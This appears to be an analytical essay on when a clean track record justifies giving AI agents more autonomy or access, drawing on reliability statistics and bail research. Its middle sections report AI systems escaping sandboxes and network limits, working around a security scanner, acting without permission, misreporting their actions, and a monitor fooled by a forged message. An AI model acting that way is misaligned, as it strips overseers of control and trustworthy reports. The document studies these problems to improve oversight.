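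Demotion has a different weakness, which is that reviewers no longer read every reply once an agent has been promoted. Suppose Agent A now works alone and the limit for demotion is a correction rate of 10 per cent. If six of its next 50 replies were bad and reviewers read them all, the rate would be 12 per cent and A would be demoted. If reviewers read only ten of the 50, they would expect to find about one of the six bad replies, and the recorded rate would be one correction in 50 replies, or 2 per cent. After a promotion, the company therefore depends much more on automatic monitoring to detect that the promotion was a mistake.

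Weber and Taneja's pilot does not resolve these problems. They used 40 to 60 prompts in each arm. One language model wrote answers and another judged them on six qualities. Preparing the agent with an expert's methods and style raised its average score from 0.717 to 0.957. They did not track any agents after promotion, so the pilot did not test whether promotion was safe. They reported no confidence intervals and presented the results as an illustration of how the system works.

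One of those results still shows how a company that looks only at the average score could easily miss a weakness. When the prompts moved to new topics, the average fell only slightly, to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear and realistic next step was just 0.770.

### Mandatory checks and continuous review

Zabolotnii (2026) argues in *Trust Is Not a Score* that good results on some measures should never make up for failing an essential one. Under this scheme, an agent may take a consequential action only if it passes every mandatory check, and an unknown result counts as a failure. For example, an agent preparing a medication order must refresh an out-of-date list of the patient's drugs and then get a qualified clinician's approval. If no clinician is available in time, the agent must wait or stop.

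Zabolotnii tested this on file changes proposed by a coding agent. He constructed 87 cases with a fault and 87 harmless ones for comparison. Of the faulty cases, 63 should be blocked and 24 sent for human review. He ran all 174 through his mandatory checks, a rule that combined warning signs into one score, and a simple permissions check.

The score rule gave three warning signs weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and blocked an action when the total reached 0.6. Zabolotnii took these settings from a software vendor's published example. Since each weight was below 0.6, no single warning sign could block an action, however serious it was. The rule let through 56 of the 63 changes that it should have blocked and all 24 that needed review. The permissions check let through 38 of the 63 and all 24. The mandatory checks stopped all 63 but at first let through seven of the 24. After Zabolotnii improved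 one of the checks, they also stopped those seven, but wrongly refused two of the 87 harmless changes.

However, the score rule did just as well once Zabolotnii chose better settings. With a low enough threshold, it made the same decision as the mandatory checks in every case. He proves that this always happens with yes-or-no warning signs if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, because any one sign is then enough to block the action. So a single score can be safe if its designers prevent good results from cancelling out a bad one, but they may not notice when their settings allow this.

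Both rules did much worse on faults that Zabolotnii had not written himself. He had another company's model write 124 new cases without access to his checks, and 35 of the 79 faulty ones got past both the mandatory checks and the improved score rule. Excluding faults that the checks were never meant to catch and two that came from errors in the test set-up, 16 of 62 got through, or 26 per cent. All the cases are artificial, so these rates should not be applied to real agents. But the result matters for promotion too, because even a very strict rule cannot take account of errors that nobody detects.

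*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes reviewing an agent's permissions whenever the evidence behind them may no longer apply. Suppose a company has tested a trading agent in calm markets and lets it trade alone. If the markets are severely disrupted, the authorization system might cut the agent's trading limits or require human approval, even though the agent has not changed. It would also reject any order the agent had queued under the old limits. The agent could regain autonomy later, up to a ceiling that the person responsible for it has set.

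This could prevent harm that a correction rate would reveal only after the agent had made mistakes. But it works only if someone has written down the assumptions behind the permission and the system can detect when one fails. Shajari tested the idea only with scripted scenarios in simulated trading. A company could sensibly use Shajari's method for changes it can foresee and correction rates for problems it did not foresee.

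### When reviewers stop looking

The argument from a good record assumes that the record counts what really happened. A correction rate does so only if reviewers catch the errors. Leaving aside needless corrections,

corrections = errors × share of errors that reviewers catch.

Agent A received nine corrections in the first window, then six, four and two. A could have been improving under a careful reviewer, or it could have made ten errors in every window while an increasingly tired reviewer caught fewer of them. In the second case, the company would be giving full autonomy to an agent that gets one reply in five wrong.

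The other conditions may not help. Weber and Taneja allow an organisation to score quality by comparing outputs with human-approved examples, so a careless reviewer could also lower the standard for the score. The person who authorises the promotion may also be the tired reviewer, who would be glad to have less to read.

Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. Feng and colleagues treat meaningless approval as an unsolved problem at level 4, and add that a misaligned agent might exploit it to get risky actions approved. Tomašev and colleagues say it is crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee reliably without excessive fatigue, which will depend on the task.

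Some evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of these requests and that over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Most of the requests may well have been harmless, so the high acceptance rate does not by itself prove carelessness. Judging how careful users are would require knowing what share of the harmful requests they accepted. Some users turn the prompts off altogether.

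Anthropic responded by having another model do much of the approving. In 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, the new system wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. A faster version missed fewer of these but wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, which would have brought back many of the interruptions that tire people out. If the system blocks an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in one session, it stops the agent and asks a human.

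The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. More importantly, Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing, just as the lender's records lack the defaults of people it turned away. The system might do better or worse on the unnoticed actions. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step back for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and that it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

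A model that monitors an agent can be fooled. Zabolotnii cites a test in which a forged message, made to look like the user's, cut a monitoring model's average suspicion score for a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7 out of ten. In 12 of 30 attempts, the score fell below the level at which the system would have stopped for human review. Anthropic tries to prevent this by hiding the agent's own explanations, and any text the agent has read from files or websites, from the model that approves its actions.

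Weber and Taneja recommend periodic seeded checks for human reviewers, though they did not test them. In a seeded check, the company plants known errors among the agent's outputs and counts how many the reviewer catches. Suppose it plants 20 errors among Agent A's recent replies and the reviewer catches four, or 20 per cent. The two corrections in A's current window then suggest about ten real errors in 50 replies, an error rate of 20 per cent and four times the ceiling. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate might be anywhere from 8 to 42 per cent. But even at 42 per cent, A would have made about five errors, still above the ceiling, and the company should not promote it.

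The planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. If they are too easy, the reviewer will seem more careful than he is. The company must also remove any that he misses before they reach a customer, and count none of the planted errors in the agent's correction rate. Even then, the test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

### OpenAI's pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

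In 2026 OpenAI twice held back a model because of how it behaved when working on its own. The first was built to work for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave some employees monitored access to it. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model then did things that earlier tests had not revealed. In one case, it got round the limits of its sealed environment and published results it was supposed to share only inside the company. In another, it deliberately worked around a security scanner. OpenAI then paused access to the model.

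Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met such limits. Their clean record partly reflected this lack of persistence, so it was poor evidence about a model that kept trying. A correction rate could also have missed the problem, because each of a model's steps can look acceptable when the whole sequence is not, as OpenAI found.

OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that watches the whole task and can pause it. Before restoring access, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited internal access, and said in July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards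 in the several weeks since.

Limited access worked here because OpenAI found the problems while few people were using the model and could still withdraw it. The case for restoring access is harder to judge because OpenAI did not say how many situations it replayed or how much work the model did in those weeks. The replays tested only failures the company already knew about, and the finding of no serious incidents relies on the new monitor having noticed any that occurred. This evidence is reasonable grounds for a limited restoration, but it would be weak grounds for removing the monitor.

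The second decision concerned GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved the model's release, which had been planned for October. The model had got better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes continued projects without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent enough to finish difficult work and keeping it from taking unauthorised actions.

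OpenAI had a more capable model and decided to allow it less, which shows the distinction between ability and permission in practice. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that tests also found the model more deceptive than its predecessor, and that in some of them it did not accurately disclose what it had done. A company that judged such an agent by the agent's own reports would have an unreliable record, however carefully its staff read them, so it would need separate logs of the agent's actions.

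Withdrawing autonomy can also take longer than detecting a problem. On 20 September, another OpenAI model got past its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the training run only about two and a half hours later. An automatic demotion rule could have prevented most of that delay if it had been able to stop the run.

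### Anthropic's stated policy

Anthropic has said in general terms what would lead it to give its models more autonomy. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude for now to behave in conventional, expected ways in nearly all cases, and to raise concerns or decline a task rather than take drastic action on its own. Anthropic calls this a stage in a relationship in which "autonomy will be extended as infrastructure and research let us trust Claude".

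Anthropic expects to give Claude more latitude as people understand AI systems better and as tools for sharing context, verifying claims and communicating improve. These conditions concern research and infrastructure, so this is not quite a promise of more freedom in return for good behaviour. Anthropic's present caution rests on problems that a year without incidents would not remove: Claude often lacks the wider context, cannot always check what people tell it or consult a colleague, and may repeat one mistake across many conversations.

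The passage sets no threshold or date, so outsiders could not tell from it whether a particular increase in autonomy was justified. A track record may well be part of the research Anthropic has in mind. The verification tools would be useful either way, because they would help people find the errors that tired reviewers miss.

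## How much a record without failures can show

The argument from a good record also assumes that the first period involved enough use to reveal the harm in question. Even if the developer counts every failure, nobody chose the users for their good behaviour, and the next stage will be just like the first, a clean record can still mislead. The system may have a dangerous fault that the first period happened not to trigger.

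Chance affects whether software fails, even if the software always does the same thing in the same circumstances. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, explain that nobody knows beforehand which circumstances will make a program fail, or when they will arise. The program's failure rate is the share of uses in which those circumstances arise.

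### The rule of three

Suppose that each use of a system has the same chance p of failing, whatever happened in the other uses. The chance that n uses all go well is then (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 100 and n is 50, this is about 61 per cent, so a system that fails on average once in a hundred uses will more often than not complete fifty without a failure.

To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians commonly look for the p that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

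(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n tasks without a failure is about 3/n, which is 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 tasks. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues give 4,602 clean uses as enough to support the same bound with 99 per cent confidence. If one of the 3,000 tasks had failed, the 3 would become about 4.7, and the bound would rise to 1.6 in 1,000.

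The fifty organisations in the earlier example ran 2,000 tasks in which the model could have altered a live computer system. If none went wrong, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.15 per cent, or 1 in 667. For criminal use by customers, the exposure was only about fifty organisations, so the bound is about 6 per cent. If the next stage has ten times as many tasks and customers, the first record is compatible with up to 30 damaged systems in the 20,000 new tasks and up to 30 criminals among the 500 new organisations. In general, the rule allows up to three failures each time the first period's exposure is repeated.

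The 95 per cent is the probability that a system that fails once in 1,000 tasks would fail at least once in 3,000. If a hundred developers each ran 3,000 tasks on such a system, about five of them would see no failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) stresses that this is different from the probability that a system is good enough. That probability also depends on how common such systems are, which the rule of three leaves out.

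When the bound on a system's failure rate is too high, a developer can sometimes reduce how reliable the system needs to be. The software-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act). Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, and extensive testing later supported that figure. An AI developer could similarly keep requiring human approval for the few actions that cannot be undone.

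### RAND's 275 million miles

The rarer a harm is, the more exposure without a failure is needed to show that a system is safe, as with self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. The RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality, which is 3 divided by the human rate, to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. When Zhao and colleagues discussed the result in 2020, Waymo, one of the leading companies, had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads.

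Bayesian inference includes what the engineers knew before the first mile, which RAND's calculation leaves out. It starts from a prior, meaning what someone believed before seeing the evidence, and shifts belief towards the possibilities that made the evidence more likely. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent confident that their cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, perhaps because a simple, thoroughly checked braking system backs up the machine-learning software. Zhao and colleagues found that 69 million miles without a fatality would then be enough.

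Their formula for a clean record of n miles is

confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n],

where θ is the prior confidence, ε the rate the engineers hoped to achieve and p the human rate. It pits a car that only just meets the engineers' target against one that is only just worse than a human driver. With a prior of 90 per cent, the odds in favour of the good car start at 9 to 1. Confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1, so the road test only has to double them, roughly. With a prior of 10 per cent, the odds start at 1 to 9, the test has to multiply them by 171, and the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

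At a prior of 50 per cent, the same formula gives 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's answer. The engineers with the strong prior therefore need about 200 million fewer miles because they claim to have equivalent evidence already. That reduction is justified only if they can say where the evidence came from.

A strong prior does not always shorten the test, either. Zhao and colleagues also considered a company that wanted to use a long record with 43 fatalities to show that its cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers. RAND's method required about 5 billion miles, while theirs required 79 billion, even with the 90 per cent prior.

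### Conservative Bayesian inference

Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone has grounds for specifying them all. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that people judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in safety-critical software sees few products and may never learn their true failure rates.

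Conservative Bayesian inference requires less from the expert, who states only the beliefs he can justify, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that this system has no dangerous fault". A calculation then finds the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with those beliefs. Zhao and colleagues used this method to calculate their mileages.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, applied it to the decision made at a gate. Someone deciding whether to expand a fleet of vehicles cares more about the chance of getting through the next stage without an accident than about the failure rate itself. Bishop and colleagues define the confidence horizon as the amount of future operation for which, given the record so far, confidence that there will be no accident stays at or above the required level.

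Let P be the prior confidence that the system has no dangerous fault and will therefore never cause this kind of accident. If it does have one, call its unknown failure rate q. After n clean uses, the chance of m more is

R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n + m)] ÷ [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n].

The bottom line is the chance of the clean record that the developer has already seen, and the top line is the chance of that record followed by m more clean uses. Now write s for (1 − q)^n, the chance that a faulty system would have got through the first period, and let the next period be k times as long as the first, so that m = kn. The formula becomes

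R = [P + (1 − P)s^(k + 1)] ÷ [P + (1 − P)s].

With P = 0.9 and k = 5, this is

R = (0.9 + 0.1s^6) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1s).

Nobody knows s, so the method uses the value that makes R smallest. Setting the derivative of R to zero gives 54s^5 + 5s^6 = 9, so s ≈ 0.69 and R ≈ 0.94. A developer who was 90 per cent confident at the start can therefore be at least 94 per cent confident of no accident over a further period five times as long.

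The table shows why the worst case lies in the middle. It assumes 1,000 clean uses, with 5,000 to come.

| Failure rate if the system is faulty | Chance that the fault stays hidden for 1,000 uses | Confidence in 5,000 more clean uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 96.1% |
| 1 in 2,700 | 69% | 94.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 96.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 99.5% |

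After a short trial without failures, the most dangerous faults are those rare enough to have escaped the trial but common enough to cause an accident soon afterwards. A system that failed once in 100 uses would almost certainly have failed already, and one that fails once in 100,000 will probably get through the next stage as well. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the estimated chance of getting through the next stage without a failure is lowest when all the probability that the system is faulty is assigned to the single worst failure rate, rather than spread over many.

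They also warn against a prior that looks cautious but leads to overconfidence. Someone who knows nothing about a faulty system might treat every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. This implies that a faulty system fails half the time on average and would rarely survive even a few uses, so a short clean record makes it look almost certain that there is no fault. In the example above, this prior would give about 99.99 per cent confidence instead of 94.

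94 per cent falls just short of the 95 per cent that a developer might require. To meet that requirement, a prior of 90 per cent supports a further period only about three times as long as the record, and one five times as long as the record needs a prior of 92 per cent.

### Growth and the calendar

If the fleet stays the same size, a one-year record with k = 5 gives a horizon of five years. A growing fleet completes the same amount of future operation in less time, so its horizon is shorter.

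Suppose that a company puts the same number of new vehicles on the road every month. The number in use grows in proportion to the time t since launch, so their total operation grows in proportion to t². The horizon ends when total operation reaches k + 1 times what it is now. Total time must then have grown by the square root of k + 1, and the time remaining is

future time = (√(k + 1) − 1) × past time.

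For k = 5 the factor is 1.45, so a year without failures supports about another year and a half of operation. The factor is the same however many vehicles the company adds each month, provided that number stays constant. The table gives some of Bishop and colleagues' results.

| Future operation ÷ past operation (k) | Future time ÷ past time, with steady growth | Prior needed for 95% confidence | Prior needed for 99% confidence |
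|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 1.45 | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 2.32 | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 9.05 | 95% | 99% |

A sudden expansion shortens the horizon much more. In one of their examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years without an accident, which would support another ten years with the same five. If it then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to ten months. If it instead adds three a month for a year and then ten a month, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. As safe operation adds to the record, the horizon grows again.

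### An illustrative growth rule for AI

Bishop and colleagues wrote about vehicles, and the following translation to AI is only an illustration. Suppose that a developer is 90 per cent confident that an agent, working behind fixed permission checks, has no fault that could cause serious damage. It wants 95 per cent confidence that there will be none before its next review. Then k is about 3, and the rule is

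risky tasks before the next review ≤ 3 × clean risky tasks so far.

With 2,000 such tasks in the first quarter, the developer could allow 6,000 in the second. If those also went well, the total would be 8,000, and the developer could allow 24,000 in the third quarter. After another quarter without failures, it could allow 96,000 in the fourth. If the developer had instead added customers at a steady rate since launch, with each running a similar number of risky tasks, the factor for k = 3 would be exactly 1, so six months without failures would support six more at the same rate of growth.

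This rule is generous, since it allows use to quadruple every quarter after the second. It is still stricter than a fixed timetable, because a developer that wanted to go from 2,000 tasks to 200,000 in one step would have to wait or find better evidence. The 5 per cent risk applies to each stage separately, so the chance of serious damage over all the stages could be as high as 10 per cent, which was the developer's initial doubt about the agent.

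The rule suits decisions about autonomy better than decisions about access. An agent might have no fault of a certain kind, especially if a simple safeguard blocks the worst actions, but it is much harder to believe that thousands of customers include no criminals. For access, the developer would do better to use the rule of three and ask whether it could tolerate the number of criminals that its bound allows.

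### Updates and correlated failures

These calculations assume that uses are independent, that the failure rate is constant and that the system does not change. A model update changes the system, and usually the failure rate too, because the new version can have faults that the old one lacked. Bishop and colleagues accept that makers update self-driving cars for the public so often that the statistical model would hold only for short periods between upgrades. AI developers have the same problem. OpenAI replaced the strongest model in its security programme four times between February and November 2026.

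After an update, a developer can still count the old version's clean uses if it can show convincingly that the new version is no less safe. Any error will then understate the new version's safety. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, also suggest that a separate safety system might keep the overall failure rate steady while the machine-learning software evolves. A sandbox could do this for an AI agent. However, they add that changes to the software also change which failures the safety system has to catch, so a sandbox that contained one model may not contain the next.

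The failure rate can also change without an update to the model, for example if attackers learn how to trick it, if the developer deploys it in a new setting, or if it deliberately avoids failing until the trial period ends.

Correlated failures violate the rule of three's assumption that trials are independent. Suppose that 3,000 tasks consist of 30 jobs, each of which an agent repeated a hundred times with nearly the same files. If the first run of a job goes well, the other 99 probably will too, so the record is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000. For 30 trials, the rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 10 per cent of jobs, a hundred times the bound of 1 in 1,000 from counting every task.

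Repeated jobs affect the confidence horizon less, because it depends on k, the ratio of future to past exposure. If the next stage repeats its jobs just as often, k is the same whether the developer counts tasks or jobs. But new customers usually bring new jobs. If the first 2,000 tasks came from 50 jobs and the next 6,000 come from 600, then k is 12 instead of 3, and the developer's confidence falls from 95 per cent to about 92.

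Copies of one model also share its faults, so a trick that works against one customer's agent may work against thousands of others on the same day. The horizon gives the chance of at least one accident but doesn't account for how many happen at once. Zhao and colleagues left correlated failures to later research, but warned in their 2020 paper that ignoring them may make a supposedly conservative estimate less conservative.

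A single accident would also end the calculation, since a system that has caused one cannot be free of dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues think losing all confidence is reasonable early on, when an accident would be a very strong alarm signal. It makes less sense later, since even a car that meets a target of one accident per 100 million kilometres has about a 10 per cent chance of having one in its first 10 million, and a 50 per cent chance by 70 million. Their method therefore best suits the early stages of a system that will eventually have some accidents, however good it is.

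### Where the prior comes from

In the worked example, the clean record raised the developer's confidence from 90 per cent before the trial to 94 per cent after it. If the next stage were a hundred times as long as the first, the worst-case confidence would be 90.5 per cent. Confidence falls back towards the prior as the planned expansion grows, because a short trial cannot rule out a fault that takes much longer to appear. Bishop and colleagues say that their reasoning does not create evidence from nothing.

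The 90 per cent figure therefore needs a good justification before any large expansion, and Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two. An organisation could point to similar products that it built in the same way and that proved free of faults, or it could show that its checks catch a known share of all faults. Both are open to doubt, because nobody can be certain that an old product had no faults, and the new one may differ from the others. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to test whether confidence of this kind leads to sound predictions.

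Claims about safety should be modest, because even expensive systems that experts have checked can have serious faults. The early software of the Space Shuttle had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini show in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* how much a small doubt about a safety assessment matters. If an assessment puts the chance of an accident at one in a billion per flight, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the true figure is 1 in 1,000, then the chance of an accident on the next flight is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times higher than the assessment claimed. Reducing the 1 per cent doubt would lower that chance far more than improving on the one-in-a-billion figure.

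The prior is even weaker for machine learning. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to be very confident that a self-driving car for public roads has no dangerous faults. They let a developer claim instead that the failure rate is below some very small figure. If the claimed limit is one accident per 100 million kilometres and each test car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, the chance of an accident in the first 100 car-months is only about 1 per cent even at that limit, so the simple formula is still a fair approximation. Over a much longer period, the risk accumulates and the approximation fails.

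An AI developer could make the same kind of claim about an agent. But OpenAI's long-running model got round its sealed environment in ways that earlier tests had not revealed, which is a reason to start with a prior well below 90 per cent. With a prior of 50 per cent, a clean record supports 95 per cent confidence only for a further period one-fifth as long as the record.

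## When those admitted differ from those left out

A developer can count every incident over a long period and still draw the wrong conclusion if the people it admitted differ from those it plans to admit next. The lender made this mistake, and a longer record of the same 600 borrowers would not have corrected it.

Selection can also happen at the end of a period, when a developer promotes the users or agents that did well. Their results then make them look better than they are. This is a different problem from the one caused by vetting applicants, where the developer doesn't learn how the rejected ones would have behaved.

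### Selective labels

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, give a formal definition of selective labels that translates easily to applicants for a restricted model. Let D be 1 if the developer admits an applicant and 0 if it does not. Let Y* be 1 if the applicant would misuse the model once admitted, and 0 otherwise. Every applicant has a Y*, including those who never get in. The developer records only Y, where

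Y = Y* if D = 1, and Y is missing if D = 0.

The developer can calculate P(Y* = 1 | D = 1), the misuse rate among the people it admitted, from its record. To decide whether to admit every applicant, it needs P(Y* = 1), the rate among all applicants. The two rates would be equal if admission were unrelated to conduct, for example if the developer chose applicants at random. A developer that vets applicants tries to admit those less likely to misuse the system, which would make the rate among those admitted lower than the rate among all applicants.

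Chen and colleagues divide what the decision-maker knows into X, the traits in the data, and U, the traits nobody recorded. For an access programme, X might include an applicant's country, employer and years of experience, and U might include an evasive answer in an interview. If both were in the data, an analyst could often correct for the selection. But U is usually missing, and a larger sample doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the rate for those admitted.

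The same difficulty affects tests of AI systems that would assist or replace human decision-makers. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the data for such tests come from the decision system people want to improve.

### Bail in New York

Much of the research on selective labels concerns bail. A judge decides whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and only a released defendant can miss a court date.

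Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, asked whether a computer program could make these decisions better. They used more than 500,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to build one that predicts who will fail to appear. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the 2017 working paper, choosing whom to jail by the program's predictions could have cut failures to appear by 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by 42.0 per cent with no increase in failures to appear. Judges had released about half of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1 per cent.

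To test such a program, researchers must account for the defendants whose conduct nobody saw. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It works if courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so that all judges see similar defendants.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 90 fail to appear. A strict judge with a similar 100 releases 80, and 10 fail to appear. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and use the program to choose the ten it ranks as riskiest to jail. If five of those ten were among the 12 who failed to appear, the program would be left with 80 released defendants and seven failures, three fewer than the strict judge had. The researchers don't have to guess what those ten would have done if released,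 because the lenient judge did release them.

Contraction cannot test a rule that releases more people than the most lenient judge did. The working paper's two headline figures required more guesswork than contraction does, because both involve releasing some people whom judges had jailed.

An AI developer can learn from its track record which members it should have rejected, because it saw what they did. It cannot learn directly which rejected applicants it should have admitted, so the record is much better evidence for tightening an admission rule than for loosening one.

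Judges may also have had good reasons that are not in the data. Of two defendants with identical files, a judge might jail the one who was drunk in court and release the one whose family came along. If so, the jailed defendants were riskier than released defendants with similar files, and the program would underestimate their risk by treating the two groups alike.

UChicago Crime Lab (2024) re-examined the New York data with a method that allows for this. The method tests whether a judge's decisions are consistent with her pursuing her own goals and predicting accurately from the file and anything else she knows. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that the method's inventor, the MIT economist Rambachan, examined 758,027 decisions and found that at least 32 per cent of judges failed this test. Hidden information therefore does not seem to explain all the apparent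 mistakes, but for many judges the data do not settle whether it does.

### Worst-case bounds

Suppose that 100,000 people apply for a restricted model. The developer admits 10,000, and two of them misuse it. The misuse rate among members is 0.02 per cent. For all applicants it is

overall rate = share admitted × rate among those admitted + share left out × rate among those left out.

The developer knows everything in this formula except the last term. If none of the 90,000 people left out would misuse the model, the misuse rate among all 100,000 applicants is 0.002 per cent, or two people. If all 90,000 would, the rate is about 90 per cent, or 90,002 people. Without further assumptions, the record is compatible with any rate between these limits.

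The developer's reason for rejecting the idea that all 90,000 excluded applicants are criminals comes from outside the record. The gap between the upper and lower limits equals the share of applicants left out, so watching the same 10,000 members for ten years would leave it at 90 percentage points.

A developer can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much worse the people left out could be. If they are at most ten times as likely as members to misuse the model, their rate is at most 0.2 per cent, and the overall rate is at most

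0.1 × 0.02% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.182%.

The upper limit has fallen from about 90 per cent to about 0.18 per cent, although the developer has learned nothing new about any applicant. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Misuse by those left out, compared with members | Highest overall rate | Most misusers among 100,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| No more likely | 0.02% | 20 |
| At most 2 times as likely | 0.04% | 38 |
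| At most 10 times | 0.18% | 182 |
| At most 100 times | 1.8% | 1,802 |
| At most 1,000 times | 18% | 18,002 |
| No limit | 90% | 90,002 |

Chance affects the answer much less than the choice of row in the table. Two cases among 10,000 members give a recorded rate of 0.02 per cent, and at 95 per cent confidence the underlying rate could be as high as about 0.06 per cent, roughly three times as much. Moving from one row to the next often changes the answer by a factor of ten.

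The developer therefore needs a good argument for the multiple it assumes. In the invented lending example, rejected applicants would have defaulted nearly seven times as often as borrowers. That figure is a poor guide for AI, because most people who default on a loan meant to repay it, whereas someone who applies for a hacking tool to rob a bank intends harm from the start. If the vetting catches most such people, the true multiple could be very large.

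The developer can sort the rejected applicants by the reason for rejecting them. Suppose that 89,000 of the 90,000 passed every check and were left out only because the programme was full, while the other 1,000 failed a check. The developer can reasonably assume that the 89,000 would behave like the programme's members, which gives about 18 misusers among them. Even if all of the other 1,000 would misuse the model, the total is about 1,020, or 1 per cent of applicants. The developer could also admit the 89,000 and keep the 1,000 out, so it would not need to know how the 1,000 would behave.

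That argument fails if the programme was full only for some kinds of applicants. If a developer admits large security firms first, its waiting list will be made up of small firms and students, who may behave differently from the large firms even if they passed the same checks.

These limits apply only to people who applied. A criminal who knows that the application requires a passport and an employer's name may never apply, but would sign up once the model is open to anyone with an email address. Generalizing from members to the public therefore requires a further assumption about people who do not appear even in the list of rejections.

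Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, reach a similar result for a harder problem, the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness to different groups. Without assumptions about how people came to be in the data, they get a range of possible answers. To get a single answer, they have to assume that selected and unselected people with the same recorded traits would have behaved alike, and that every kind of person had a real chance of selection.

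### Promoting the lucky

Promoting agents on their results makes them look more reliable than they are, even when the developer admits everyone. Suppose a company tries out 1,000 agents, each of which gets 5 per cent of its tasks wrong, and promotes those that complete 50 tasks without an error. Each agent has a 7.7 per cent chance of passing (0.95^50), so about 77 pass, with a combined record of 3,850 tasks and no errors. Their error rate is still 5 per cent, so the company should expect about 190 errors in their next 3,850 tasks.

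The agents have not changed. The company chose 77 lucky ones from a group of equally good agents, and their luck did not continue. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A group chosen for extreme results will usually be closer to the average the next time, because luck contributed to those results.

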